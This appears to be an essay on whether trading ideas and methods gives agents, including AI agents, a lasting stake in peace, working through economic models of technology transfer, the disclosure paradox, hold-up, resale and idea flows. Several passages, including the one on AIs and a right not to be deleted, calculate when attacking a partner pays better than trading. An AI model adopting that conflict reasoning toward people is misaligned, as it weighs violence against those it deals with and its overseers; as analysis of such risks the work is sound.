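Beladi, Jones and Marjit (1996) note in *Technology for Sale* that if methods are the only difference affecting relative prices between countries, transferring them removes the basis for trade in goods. This leaves only payments for the technology, or bribes to persuade the recipient to adopt it. If the buyer pays the whole fee at once, neither side depends on the other afterwards. If it pays every year, the seller would lose the payments if relations broke down, while the buyer would keep the method and save the money, so the buyer has a reason to want the seller gone unless a court or some other penalty stands in the way.

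### Methods that help the buyer to arm

So far we have assumed that a method only makes its user richer, but many methods also make the user stronger in a conflict. In *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) study a technological leader that can share what it knows with a laggard. Each country divides its resources between weapons and consumer goods, and better technology helps it make both. With some probability the countries stay at peace and consume what they made. Otherwise they fight over their combined output, and each takes a share equal to its share of the weapons.

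A laggard that is far enough behind makes only weapons, since it has more to gain from the leader's output than from its own. A small improvement in its technology then only lets it make more weapons, which makes the leader poorer. This happens when the laggard is less than a third as productive as the leader if conflict is certain, or less than a seventh as productive if conflict and peace are equally likely. Above these thresholds, the laggard also makes consumer goods, and the leader gains from its progress.

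Suppose that conflict is certain and that the leader could produce 1 if it made no weapons. By the paper's formulas, the leader ends up with about 0.54 if the laggard is a tenth as productive, 0.35 if the laggard is three-tenths as productive, and 0.50 if the two are equally productive. So the leader would share nothing with the weakest laggard but everything with the one at three-tenths, provided that the laggard could use the technology.

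Camacho and colleagues compared their model with data on cross-border patents from 1995 to 2018, using sanctions as a sign of conflict. Leaders transferred less technology to laggards than other pairs of countries transferred to each other. This was the case when there was conflict, when the technological gap was larger and when the laggard was less able to absorb technology. The model leaves out trade in goods, so it cannot show whether a profitable trade would have made the leader more willing to share. It still suggests that an agent selling a method should worry about what the buyer can build with it, as well as about losing a customer.

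A related danger arises while the transfer is under way. Salib and Goldstein point out that a party that is stronger now but expects its rival to overtake it has a reason to attack early. They argue that contracts avoid this problem because both sides gain from them. But if A got its new sensor method through a contract, the method would add nothing to total output. It would also strengthen A at B's expense, unless A paid B the whole gain.

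### A list of ideas that both sides can count

Real agents would have more than two methods to exchange, which would seem to postpone the problem. Suppose two agents have 10,000 exchanges of ideas to make, one per round, and both know the number. Each exchange is worth 3 to each side. As in Salib and Goldstein's game, an attack yields 5,000 against a peaceful partner, or 1,000 to each side if both attack. For simplicity, this example ignores discounting.

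An agent that counts only its remaining gains will not attack during the first 8,334 exchanges. After that, only 1,666 exchanges remain, worth 4,998, and attacking becomes the better choice, so the last sixth of the list gives no protection.

Agents that look further ahead have a worse problem, which game theorists find by backward induction, reasoning from the last round to the first. It goes like this:

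1. When no ideas are left, the agents are back in the prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000.
2. At the last exchange, both agents know that war will follow. If both trade, each gets 3 and then 1,000, or 1,003 in all. An agent that attacks a trading partner gets 5,000. If the partner attacks, attacking in return brings 1,000 and trading brings nothing. Both therefore attack, and the last exchange never takes place.
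3. At the exchange before that, the agents know that they will fight in the next round. Trading is again worth only 1,003, so both attack.

The same calculation applies to every earlier exchange, including the first. A longer list of ideas does not help, because agents that expect a war before the later exchanges place no value on those exchanges. With a million ideas to exchange, trading in the first round would still be worth 1,003.

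Salib and Goldstein themselves apply this reasoning to AI rights. They argue that giving AIs a right not to be deleted will not prevent conflict if the AIs expect humans to withdraw it eventually. In a footnote, they model this as a number of rounds with the right followed by a last round without it. The same objection applies to contracts for ideas if both sides can foresee when the ideas will run out.

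An agent that is ahead of its partner may have a stock of finished methods to sell. Both sides can count those methods, even though nobody can list all the ideas that anyone will ever have.

### What would stop the unravelling

Backward induction requires each agent to expect the other to follow the argument through all 10,000 steps, and to expect the other to expect the same of it. People may well not reason this way, and AI agents might not either. But these limits do little to prevent an attack here, because each exchange is worth so little compared with an attack. An agent that plans to attack in the next round might consider attacking now instead. By waiting, it gains 3 more if its partner stays peaceful for both rounds, but loses 1,000 if its partner attacks first. It should therefore attack now if it thinks the chance of its partner attacking first is more than about 3 in 1,000.

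The argument also holds only if the agents would go to war after their last exchange. If defences are so strong that an attack would not be worthwhile even between agents with nothing to trade, the agents will be at peace after the last exchange and have no reason to attack before it.

Uncertainty about when the ideas will run out can also help sustain trade. Suppose there is a fixed chance after each exchange that another useful idea will follow, so the agents never know that a round is the last. This chance works like a discount factor, so it must be at least 99.94% for trade to be worth as much as an attack. At 99%, the agents can expect only 100 exchanges, worth 300, and will attack despite the uncertainty. Uncertainty about the number of ideas also doesn't help if the agents know that the number is below some limit. An agent that reached the limit would know that no ideas were left,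 so the agents could reason backward from that point.

New ideas would have to keep arriving at a rate that both agents expect to last. Otherwise, the agents need something else to trade when they run out of ideas to exchange. Suppose that B makes sensors quickly because there is a mineral deposit beside its factory, and A makes batteries quickly because its local power is cheap. They could exchange every method they know and still gain from trading batteries for sensors. If that trade is worth 3 a round to each of them and their discount factor is 0.9995, its future is worth 6,000 to each, so neither has to attack when they have exchanged the last idea.

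## Getting paid for knowledge that must be shown before it is sold

In the examples so far, buyers knew what a method was worth before they had it. Usually a buyer can't tell what a method is worth until it has seen it, and by then it no longer has to pay. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, called this a fundamental paradox in the demand for information, and economists now call it the disclosure paradox. If the paradox stops agents from selling ideas at all, they have no future trade in ideas to lose by attacking one another.

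### The paradox, move by move

Suppose that an inventor has an idea that would earn a manufacturer 100. She can earn 30 by using it secretly herself, but would earn nothing once the manufacturer used it too. (*NDAI Agreements* (2025) gives the inventor a similar fallback, equal to some fraction of the idea's value.) There are two moves:

1. The inventor shows the manufacturer the idea or keeps it to herself.
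2. If she has shown it, the manufacturer pays her or refuses.

A manufacturer that has seen the idea will earn 100 from it whether or not it pays the inventor, so it pays nothing. The inventor foresees this and expects to earn 0 if she shows the idea and 30 if she keeps it to herself. She therefore keeps it, and the idea earns 30 instead of the 100 it could have earned.

Paying first does not solve the problem, because the manufacturer does not know what it would get. Arrow suggested that such a buyer might go by the average value of similar information in the past. If one idea in five is worth 100 and the rest are worthless, the manufacturer will pay at most 20. An inventor with a good idea would rather keep her 30, so only worthless ideas would be on sale and the manufacturer should pay nothing. If two ideas in five were good, the price could reach 40 and good ideas would sell, but for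 less than half their value. If AI agents could write up worthless ideas convincingly at almost no cost, good ideas would presumably be a smaller share of those on offer.

Arrow pointed out that the paradox disappears if the seller keeps a property right in the use of the idea, because the buyer can then look first and pay only if it wants to use the idea. But he doubted that law could protect ideas completely, because using an idea productively reveals at least part of it, and an item of information is hard to define sharply enough to tell it from similar ones. *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002) adds that a court may be unable to establish where an idea came from, especially if the buyer could plausibly have developed it alone. A highly capable AI agent could claim to have developed almost any idea alone.

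Some sellers can prove an idea's worth without revealing it. For example, the owner of a fast program for factoring large numbers can factor a number that the buyer chooses. The buyer then knows what the program can do, but they still have to agree on whether the buyer pays before or after receiving the code.

### Two kinds of hold-up

The inventor's problem is one kind of hold-up, but economists more often use the word for another kind. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, imagine a printing press that its owner leases to a publisher for $5,500 a day. The rent just covers the $4,000 daily cost of the press and the $1,500 cost of running it. The only other interested publisher would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut the rent to just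 over $3,500, because the owner has no better offer. Without the second publisher, the rent could fall to about $2,500, which is the running cost plus the $1,000 a day that the press would bring in elsewhere.

The owner can also push for a higher rent by alleging a breakdown or threatening to remove the press, because a newspaper loses heavily if it cannot print for even a short time.

In *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) describes how a buyer and a supplier can come to depend on each other. Many suppliers may compete for a contract, but few alternatives remain once one of them has invested in something it cannot use elsewhere without loss. This dependence can also develop gradually, as people learn skills on the job that are worth less elsewhere.

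The two kinds of hold-up have opposite causes. The publisher can underpay the press owner because the owner depends on the publisher for up to $2,000 a day and would lose that by leaving. The manufacturer can refuse to pay the inventor because she ended its dependence on her by showing it the idea, so it would lose nothing if she left. A press owner who accepts $3,500 will still want the publisher's business tomorrow, and the publisher will still want the press, but the manufacturer wants nothing more from the inventor unless she has another idea.

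A sale of knowledge can lead to the first kind if the buyer invests in something that only the seller can keep working. A manufacturer might build a factory around a process that needs the inventor's adjustments every week. The inventor could then raise her price, and the manufacturer would have a reason to keep her in business.

But parties that foresee this squeeze try to avoid it. Klein and colleagues expect publishers to hold standby equipment that they would not otherwise need, and investors to prefer assets that don't lock them in. The parties may also merge. Newspaper publishers generally own their presses, whereas book publishers, who can wait and can use a press anywhere in the country, generally do not. Williamson reports that by 2006 researchers had carried out more than 800 empirical tests of his theory, with broadly favourable results. Those tests concern how firms organise their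 business, but they suggest that agents would try to avoid depending heavily on a partner. If two agents merged for this reason, the merger would end the danger of an attack between them, but fear of losing trade would play no part in that.

### Paying for silence

An inventor without legal protection can still sell her silence after she has shown her idea. *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (Anton and Yao, 2005) summarises their 1994 model, in which the inventor shows her whole idea to one of two competing firms for free. That firm could then use the idea without paying, so she threatens to give it to the competitor unless the firm pays her. Anton and Yao call this the blackmail model.

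Suppose the idea earns 100 for a firm that has it alone and 30 for each firm if both have it. If the first firm offers her nothing, she can go to the second, which would pay up to 30 for it. The second firm doesn't have to trust her description, because it can promise her a share of the idea's profits, and a worthless idea would earn none. The first firm must therefore offer her about 30 to keep her from going to its competitor. It keeps about 70, instead of the 30 it would earn if both firms had the idea.

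The seller's threat to tell a second firm is credible because she would gain by carrying it out. The threat also requires some competition between the firms, but not too much. If they would undercut each other until neither made a profit, the second firm would pay nothing for the idea, and the first could safely ignore her. If no second firm could use the idea, she would have no one else to tell.

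The remedy needs no property right in the idea, but the model assumes that someone can observe the firms' profits and enforce contracts based on them. Agents without courts might use instalments instead, with the buyer paying the inventor a little each day to stay silent for another day. That could look like a lasting relationship in which both sides have something to lose.

However, it gives the buyer little reason to keep the peace. The buyer already has the idea and needs only the inventor's silence. It could get that by destroying her, and would then earn the full 100 instead of 70. To protect herself, the inventor could arrange for the idea to go to the competitor if anything happened to her. An attack would then leave the buyer with 30 instead of 70. AI agents could easily make such arrangements by leaving copies with others. Their protection would come from the threat of disclosure,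 so it would last only until the competitor found the idea independently.

### Showing part and selling the rest

A seller can also disclose part of an idea to show what the rest is worth. In Anton and Yao's 2002 model, two firms are trying to develop the same product, which makes money only if just one of them succeeds. The seller has knowledge that would improve a firm's chances. She discloses some of it to both firms, which then bid for the rest.

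Disclosing part of her knowledge does not by itself prove that the seller has more, so she also puts up a bond, which she forfeits if the buyer makes no profit. Suppose that success is worth 100 to a firm, that each firm has a 20% chance of success on its own, and that her full knowledge would raise this to 60%. Under their formulas, a seller with a bond of 5 discloses enough to raise both firms' chances to 50%. She then sells the rest under a contract that pays her 45 if only the buyer succeeds and costs her 5 otherwise. The buyer has a 30% chance of being the only one to succeed, so the contract is worth 10 to her on average. A seller whose full knowledge would raise a firm's chances only to 50% could disclose all of it and take the same contract, but she would earn 7.5 on average, the same as she could have earned without pretending to have more to sell.

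With a bond of 10 instead of 5, the seller would disclose less, bringing the firms only to 40%, and would earn 20. With no bond, she would have to disclose everything and would earn nothing. Anton and Yao warn that an inventor who spends all her money developing an idea may therefore get little for it. In their 2005 article, they add that a seller who can legally protect one part of her knowledge should sell that part first and use the proceeds as a bond for the rest.

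This sale leaves the seller with a one-sided stake in the buyer's success until the product succeeds or fails. The buyer already has all her knowledge and would avoid paying her 45 if the product succeeded and she was no longer there to collect.

### Selling evidence in small pieces

In *Selling Information*, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) study a sale spread over time. A firm is considering hiring someone for a project but doesn't know whether she is competent. If she is, she can prove it, but once the firm has seen the proof, it has no reason to pay for it. They show when it is best for her to give away part of the information at the start and sell the rest "in dribs and drabs".

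The following numbers show how this can work, though they are not theirs. Suppose the firm gains 120 if it hires a competent contractor, loses 120 if it hires an incompetent one and gets 0 if it hires nobody. It thinks this contractor has a one-in-four chance of being competent. She offers three tests, all of which a competent contractor passes. An incompetent one passes the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 1/2, and always fails the third. The firm pays for each test beforehand, and she charges the most it would pay.

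| Tests passed | Firm's estimate that she is competent | Value to the firm of all remaining tests | Price of the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 30 | 0 |
| One | 1/2 | 60 | 30 |
| Two | 2/3 | 40 | 40 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | – |

The first test is free because, even if she passes, hiring her would only break even on average. The second test is worth 30 to the firm because she has a three-in-four chance of passing it, and hiring her would then be worth 40 on average. Before the third test, the firm could already hire her for an expected gain of 40. Testing her first would raise that gain to 80 by letting the firm avoid the loss if she is incompetent, so the firm will pay another 40.

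A competent contractor therefore earns 70. If she had sold all the tests together at the start, she would have earned only 30. If she had given the first test away and sold the other two together, she would have earned 60. With smaller and smaller tests after the free one, her earnings would approach a limit of about 83 (120 times the natural logarithm of 2).

A competent contractor can't get the full 120 because the firm has to pay before it sees each result. She collects 30 for the second test and 40 for the third, or 70 in total. An incompetent contractor who passes the free test also collects 30 for the second and has an even chance of collecting 40 for the third, so she earns 50 on average. The two types are equally common at that stage, so contractors earn 60 on average, the same as from a single sale. Selling the evidence in smaller pieces moves money from the incompetent to the competent,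 but some of it always goes to people who will fail a later test. A contractor also can't take back evidence that the firm has already seen. The firm can use that evidence to decide without her, so it will pay only to remove the doubt that remains.

Hörner and Skrzypacz find that a third party allows the seller to extract the maximum surplus. A trusted intermediary could do this by taking a deposit of 120 from the firm and examining all the evidence in private. If the contractor is competent, it gives her the money and the firm the evidence. Otherwise it returns the deposit. Payment now depends on the result, so a competent contractor gets everything and an incompetent one gets nothing. (Secure hardware that inspected an idea and then forgot it might serve the same purpose.)

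All this works only if the evidence can be divided into pieces. A contractor can solve one part of a problem at a time, but some methods are useless until the last step is known. A buyer would pay little for the early steps of such a method, and the seller would face the original paradox again at the last step.

### When a slower sale brings in more

In the contractor example, selling slowly changed who got the money but not the average revenue. *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement* (Rivera Mora and Rodriguez, working paper, December 2025) shows this more generally, using a model in which the seller knows no more than the buyer about the facts but can offer tests that reveal them. If the buyer and seller start with the same beliefs, selling over any number of rounds brings in exactly the same average revenue as a single sale.

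If the buyer and seller have different beliefs, the seller expects to earn more by taking longer. In Rivera Mora and Rodriguez's example, a manager must decide whether to update a firewall. The right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The manager is 90% sure that the company's data are safe, and so would pay only 1/10 for certainty. The seller thinks the data are equally likely to be safe or vulnerable.

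The seller begins with a free test, which always raises an alarm if the data are vulnerable and does so one time in nine if they are safe. After an alarm, the manager thinks the data are equally likely to be vulnerable or safe, and will pay 1/2 for a conclusive test. The manager puts the probability of an alarm at 1/5 and so expects to pay 1/10, the same as before. But the seller puts it at 5/9 and so expects to earn 5/18, almost three times as much.

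The extra revenue exists only in the seller's estimate. If the manager's beliefs were right, the seller would earn 1/10 on average either way. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez show that when the parties disagree strongly enough to keep disagreeing until the truth is fully known, each additional round raises the seller's expected revenue. But the total stays below a fixed limit, so later rounds add less and less. AI agents copied from one model and trained on the same data would probably start with similar beliefs and so have little reason to prolong a sale.

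Splitting information can raise revenue for a different reason when the buyer wants evidence to show to others. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) gives the example of a landowner who can buy an engineer's report before selling a plot to builders. The land is stable with probability 3/4, and is worth 1 if stable and 0 if not. The owner can hide a bad report, and builders cannot see whether she bought a report at all. If they expect her not to buy one, they will pay 3/4 for the land when she shows no report. A good report, which has probability 3/4, then adds only 1/4 to the price, so the engineer must charge less than 3/16 to be certain of a sale.

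Now suppose that the land is stable if it has no sinkholes or if the soil is compact enough, and that each condition has an even chance of being true. The engineer can sell a separate report on each for just under 1/8. The owner gains by buying another report whether builders expect none or only one, so she buys both and the engineer earns nearly 1/4. Selling two reports earns him more money but doesn't make anyone depend on him for longer, since the owner can buy both on the same day.

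### How long the buyer needs the seller

A gradual sale gives the buyer a reason to keep dealing with the seller for a while. In the contractor example, the remaining tests are worth 30 to the firm at first. Their value rises to 60 after the free test because the firm now seriously considers hiring her. It then falls to 40 and finally to 0. A free sample can therefore make a buyer more dependent on the seller, but each paid test after it reduces the firm's dependence.

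The firm's dependence is smaller than these figures if it has to pay for the tests. At the prices in the table, the contractor charges as much as each test is worth, so the firm would lose nothing if she disappeared. If they split the value equally, the firm would lose 30 if she disappeared after the free test, 20 after the next and nothing after the last. So a seller who wanted protection as well as money would have to charge less than the buyer was willing to pay.

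Cutting the information into more pieces does not raise the total either. After the free test, a thousand tests of the same contractor would still be worth no more than 60 to the firm. The firm would wait longer, but an attack worth more than 60 would be just as attractive. Both sides can also count the pieces, so the backward reasoning that applies to a list of ideas applies here too. An intermediary gets the seller the most money but completes the sale in one step, after which the buyer no longer needs the seller. Agents that trade often might come to depend on the intermediary instead of on each other.

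A buyer may also pay for an idea it has already seen because it wants the next one. Bergemann and Ottaviani (2021), in *Information Markets and Nonmarkets*, observe that trade in information may work only with sophisticated contracts or reputation, and Klein and colleagues expect firms to rely on the threat of withdrawing future business. If the inventor's next idea would be worth 100 to the manufacturer and she would sell it for 40, cheating her out of 40 today would lose the manufacturer a gain of 60 later. The manufacturer therefore does better by paying her, provided that she has another idea and that the manufacturer will have a reason to pay for that one too.

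## Resale: how buyers become competing sellers

Anyone who buys an idea can sell copies of it, so each sale can give the inventor a competitor. The manufacturer will have no reason to buy the inventor's next idea from her if it can get a copy more cheaply from one of her other customers.

In *Reselling information*, Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun (2024) work out how resale affects prices. Their simplest case has one seller and two buyers, and the information is worth 1 to each buyer. The buyers know this, so the disclosure paradox does not arise. Agents meet in pairs at random times, and any pair that can gain from a deal makes it and splits the gain equally. If buyers cannot resell, each pays the seller 1/2.

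### The price once two agents have a copy

Now suppose that buyers can resell and one of them already has a copy. The other can buy from the original seller or from that buyer. Let m be the rate at which each pair gets chances to trade, divided by the rate at which the agents discount the future. For example, if a pair meets once a month on average and the agents discount at 5% a year, m is 12/0.05, or 240.

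A gain of 1 at an agent's next meeting with a particular partner is worth m/(1 + m) today. The remaining buyer has two possible sellers, so he meets a seller twice as often, and a gain of 1 at his next meeting with either of them is worth 2m/(1 + 2m). Each seller has an even chance of being the one he meets next, so the chance to sell at that meeting is worth half as much to her, m/(1 + 2m) per unit of the price.

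At a price of p, the seller therefore gains this much by selling now instead of waiting:

p − p × m/(1 + 2m) = p(1 + m)/(1 + 2m)

The buyer gains this much by buying now:

(1 − p) − (1 − p) × 2m/(1 + 2m) = (1 − p)/(1 + 2m)

An equal split requires p(1 + m) = 1 − p, so

p = 1/(2 + m)

The price is about 0.083 when m is 10 and 0.0098 when m is 100. With m at 100, a seller who lets the buyer go loses about half of the sale's value to her, because the other holder may meet him first. The buyer loses only about 0.5% of his gain by waiting, so they gain equally from dealing now only if the price is very low.

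When trading is faster, the buyer loses less by waiting, but the seller's risk of losing him stays the same. At a 5% discount rate, a buyer who values an idea at $1 million pays about $4,100 for it if pairs meet once a month. Software agents that met once a second would pay less than a cent.

This result is less obvious than it looks, because the buyer never bargains with both sellers in the same meeting. In the classic Diamond paradox, even a small cost of going to another seller lets every seller charge a high price. Ali and colleagues point out that this doesn't happen if buyers have even slight bargaining power.

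### Nobody wants to buy first

The low price of the second copy also lowers the price of the first. Suppose trading is very fast and the seller asks the first buyer for 0.3. If he accepts, he gains 0.7. If he declines, there is an even chance that the seller next meets the other buyer, who buys. The first buyer can then get a copy for almost nothing and gain nearly 1. Otherwise he meets the seller again and can still gain 0.7. Waiting is therefore worth about 0.85, so he waits. The other buyer reasons the same way, and the first price falls towards zero too. Solving the model's equations gives a first price of (2 + 3m)/(2 + m)², which is 0.22 when m is 10 and 0.029 when m is 100.

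The seller can do better by choosing one buyer and refusing to sell to the other until the chosen one has bought. The chosen buyer has no chance of buying second, so he bargains as if he were the only customer and pays 1/2.

When trading is fast, neither the seller nor the other buyer wants to break this rule, even if they happen to meet first. A deal between them would create a value of 1 to share, but would leave the seller with almost nothing to earn from the chosen buyer. If they wait, the seller can expect 1/2 from the chosen buyer, and the other buyer can expect a copy worth 1 for almost nothing, which gives them about 1.5 together. Ali and colleagues calculate that the refusal is credible when m is above about 5. With slower trading, they would lose too much by waiting.

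Ali and colleagues prove that when buyers can resell, trading is fast, and behaviour depends only on who already has the information, the seller cannot get a substantial price from more than one buyer. With ten buyers, she would earn 5 if nobody could resell, but no more than about 0.5 if everyone could.

### Selling a place in the queue

The seller can earn more by letting only one of the two buyers prepay for the right to get the information second. He receives nothing when he prepays. She then sells the information to the other buyer for 1/2. Once that buyer has a copy, he and the seller compete to supply it, so the buyer who prepaid gets it for almost nothing.

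Prepaying therefore saves a buyer about 1/2. Only one buyer can prepay, and a buyer who hesitates may lose the chance, so the seller can charge nearly the full 1/2. She collects about 1/2 from each buyer, as she would if nobody could resell. With more buyers, she takes prepayments from all but one.

Only one buyer can hold a given place in the queue, even though the information itself is nonrival. For comparison, Ali and colleagues consider a single-copy good worth 1 to each of two buyers. Their equation gives it a price of m/(1 + m), or 0.99 when m is 100, because each buyer fears losing it to the other.

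Solving the equations at different speeds gives these prices:

| m | Second copy | First copy, sold to whoever comes first | First copy, sold to a chosen buyer | Prepayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.0098 | 0.029 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Faster trading ruins a seller who sells to whoever comes first, but it brings the prepayment closer to 1/2. AI agents that trade very quickly would therefore have a strong reason to use a prepayment scheme of this kind.

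The scheme does not require anyone to promise not to resell. But it does depend on several assumptions:

- Every agent can trade with every other, and the information is worth the same to each buyer. Ali and colleagues expect the main results to survive if values differ, but do not prove it.
- Everyone can see who has prepaid and who has a copy. Ali and colleagues suggest recording prepayments on a blockchain, a public ledger that buyers could check before paying. They add that a contract on such a ledger could not stop resale itself, because it would not detect a copy sold elsewhere.
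- A buyer is no worse off when others have the information too.
- Everyone expects the scheme to be followed. The same market can also settle into the outcome in which all prices are close to zero.

Buyers must also be sure that the information exists, since a fraud with nothing to sell could collect prepayments and disappear.

### Who can sell to whom

Resale threatens a seller less when customers cannot reach one another. In *A decentralized model of information pricing in networks*, Polanski (2007) showed how the price of information depends on the pattern of links between those who have it and those who want it. In *Bottleneck links, essential intermediaries, and competing paths of diffusion in networks*, Manea (2021) extended the model to several sellers and to buyers who value the information differently, and found a simple formula for what each seller earns.

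How much the seller earns from a buyer depends on whether the information can reach that buyer by more than one route. If it can, the seller earns nothing, because the buyer can wait until two of its contacts have copies and then let them compete. If there is only one route, every agent along it takes a share of what the next one gains. With equal bargaining power, the seller gets half the value to a buyer one link away, a quarter of the value to a buyer two links away, and so on.

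In the earlier example with one seller and two buyers, if the buyers have no link to each other, each pays the seller 0.5 and she earns 1. If she can reach only the first buyer, and he can reach the second, he will resell for 0.5. A copy is therefore worth 1.5 to him, and he pays her 0.75. If all three can trade with each other, she earns nothing, so she would gain by cutting her link to one of the buyers.

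In Manea's model the seller earns zero, less than the 1/2 that Ali and colleagues allow her when she chooses a first buyer. Manea recognises the 1/2 outcome too, but excludes it by requiring every pair that can trade to do so with some probability. In both models, she cannot earn anything substantial from the second buyer without an arrangement such as prepayment.

A small number of links is enough to remove the seller's profit. Manea shows that she earns nothing if each of her contacts is linked to another of her contacts. In a large network with randomly placed links, her profit almost certainly disappears once the average number of links per agent is slightly above the natural logarithm of the number of agents, which is about 14 for a million agents. AI agents that communicate over the internet could easily have more contacts than that, unless their owners restricted whom they could deal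 with.

### Buyers who keep an idea to themselves

A buyer may also choose not to resell because he profits from his rivals' ignorance. Muto (1986), in *An Information Good Market with Symmetric Externalities*, studied how far information spreads when each new holder reduces its value to the others. According to Nakayama (1991), in *Bargaining for an Information Good with Externalities*, Muto found that the information may stop spreading or may reach every buyer, depending on the size of that reduction.

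Nakayama's own model gives a condition for when it stops. Let E(k) be the profit of each holder when there are k of them. A holder who resells to j new buyers can charge them at most their whole profit. Including his own, he then gets no more than (1 + j) × E(k + j). If there are more than two holders, none of them will resell if

E(k) ≥ (1 + j) × E(k + j)

for every possible j.

Suppose a new manufacturing method earns 100 for a single holder, 55 each for two holders, 40 each for three, 15 each for four, 5 each for five and nothing for six or more. An inventor who sells it to two firms can earn up to 120, which is more than the 100 she could earn by using it alone. A firm that resold it to a fourth user would get at most 30, and one that resold it to two more would get at most 15. Both are less than the 40 it earns by not reselling, so the firms keep the method to themselves. But if four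 holders could earn 25 each, a firm could get up to 50 by reselling, and the agreement would break down. Nakayama warns that it may also break down if firms can resell undetected.

This solves the inventor's revenue problem without making the holders depend on one another. Each holder earns less when there are more holders, which stops the three from reselling but also gives them a reason to attack one another. Each would earn 55 instead of 40 if one of the others disappeared, and 100 if both did.

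Polanski's *Communication networks, externalities and the price of information* describes a more dangerous case, in which a company creates a deadly virus and its antidote and offers the know-how to rival countries. A country that bought the know-how would have good reason not to sell it to its rival, but buying it would hardly make the country more peaceful.

### How every copy creates another supplier

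Ordinary resale removes holders' need for each other, though it does not give them this reason to attack. With prepayment, the buyers need the seller most just before she releases the information. The buyer who has prepaid expects a copy worth 1 for almost nothing, and would lose that value if she disappeared. She does not need him in the same way, because she already has his money. Once the other buyer has a copy, the seller can expect to earn almost nothing more, and once both have copies, neither needs her.

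The prepayment scheme pays the seller well because nobody will need her later. A buyer prepays so that he can get the information almost free once other agents can supply it. If he expected to keep needing the seller and paying her full price, a place in the queue would be worth much less to him.

Agents without a copy also become less dependent on any one supplier as copies spread. Suppose that k agents have the information and one buyer is still without it. The same bargaining argument gives a price of

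1/(2 + (k − 1)m)

With m at 100, and ignoring the slightly longer wait for a seller, his dependence on any one holder changes as follows:

| Holders | Price | Price if one holder disappeared | Buyer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | None for sale | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.0098 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.0050 | 0.0098 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.0033 | 0.0050 | 0.002 |

A second holder makes the information cheap but barely reduces the buyer's dependence on the first, because losing either one would leave the buyer with a single seller again. A third holder almost ends that dependence, because if any one of them disappears, the other two keep the price low, much as Brazilian farmers did for Chinese soybean importers. In a large market where everyone can trade with everyone else, exit costs therefore collapse after the first few sales, even for agents that have not yet bought a copy.

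## Trading a steady flow of new ideas

Resale makes copies of existing ideas cheap, but it can't supply ideas that nobody has had yet. An agent with copies of everything its partner knows today may still want what the partner finds out next year. Trade over a finite list of ideas breaks down because agents can reason backward from the last one, which they can't do if neither side can foresee a last idea. This is the strongest reply to the argument that trade in knowledge creates no lasting dependence, but how far it holds depends on how soon an agent could get the same ideas without its partner.

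### What a break would cost

Suppose a partner supplies n new ideas a year, and each adds v a year to the agent's income from then on. If relations broke down, the agent would still get the new ideas through its own research, imitation or leakage, but each would arrive L years late, where L is the catch-up lag.

For the first L years after the break, the agent gets none of the new ideas. After that they arrive at the old rate, but always L years late, so the agent stays n·L ideas behind. If r is the yearly discount rate, an income of v a year forever is worth v/r today, and a payment of 1 due in L years is worth e^(−rL). Getting one idea L years late therefore costs

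v(1 − e^(−rL))/r

The agent suffers n such losses every year. The value today of all of them together is

n·v·(1 − e^(−rL))/r²

With four ideas a year (n), each worth 10 a year (v), and a discount rate of 5% (r), the agent loses about 780 from a break if it needs a year to catch up and about 199 if it needs three months. When the lag (L) is short, the loss is close to n·L·v/r, so halving the lag roughly halves the loss.

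For comparison, consider a partner that supplies copper or electricity worth 40 a year to the agent. Losing that supply would cost 800 if nothing could ever replace it, but only 39 if the agent found an equally good supplier after a year. A one-year lag in ideas costs almost as much as losing the copper forever. The buyer of copper is back where it was once the new supplier delivers, while the agent that is a year behind on ideas stays a year behind. (The comparison favours ideas a little, because they accumulate. After ten years, the partner's ideas would be adding 400 a year to the agent's income, and the copper still only 40.)

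The formula does not include ideas an agent has already received. An agent that has received four ideas a year for fifty years earns 2,000 a year from them. It would keep that income after a break, so it would lose the same 780 as an agent that started trading yesterday.

Real ideas also go out of date, but this removes only part of the loss from lagging behind. If each idea lost half its value every year, the loss would fall from 780 to about 565 with a one-year lag, and from 199 to about 183 with a three-month lag. Most of the loss remains because an agent that is slightly behind misses each idea when it is most valuable.

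Payment changes who depends on whom. With a one-year lag, an agent would pay at most about 9.75 to have an idea now instead of later, although the idea is worth 200. If the two sides split that gain equally, the agent pays about 4.88 for each idea. If they then stopped trading, the agent would lose 390 from getting ideas late, net of the payments it saves, and the partner would lose 390 in payments.

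The formula also leaves out the cost of catching up. If the agent had to spend 5 on research for each idea it used to get from its partner, the loss would rise by about 380. Even an agent that could reproduce its partner's ideas at once would lose something from a break if the research was expensive.

### Falling behind and slowing down

So far the cut-off agent has stayed a fixed distance behind its old partner, but it may not be able to keep up. If it could find only half as many of the ideas each year, the gap would widen every year and the loss would be 8,000 instead of 780. If it could find none, the loss would be 16,000.

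Taylor (1994), in *"Once-off" and Continuing Gains from Trade*, draws the same distinction for countries. In his model, firms race to find cheaper ways of making each product. When two countries open their borders to trade, income can rise at once (the once-off gain), and incomes in both countries grow faster from then on (the continuing gain). Growth speeds up because inventors can sell to customers in both countries, so research pays better, and because some research may move to the country that does it more cheaply.

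Taylor's formulas imply that trade has a large effect even between identical countries. Suppose each country could improve every product once a year if all its people did research, each improvement cuts costs by a fifth, and people discount the future at 5% a year. Without trade, a given product would improve about once every six years in each country, compared with about once every three years with trade. Neither country has a comparative advantage in anything, but each can use what the other discovers.

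In this model, wider differences in how well the countries make particular goods increase the one-time gain but do not change the continuing gain. So the two agents that made batteries and sensors could still gain by sharing improvements to both, even though exchanging their methods had removed their reason to swap batteries for sensors.

The continuing gain is unequal, because trade speeds up a country's growth more the smaller it is relative to its partner. A large agent that trades ideas with a small one would therefore lose less if the trade ended. If the large agent is also the one that could win a war, its loss is the one that matters.

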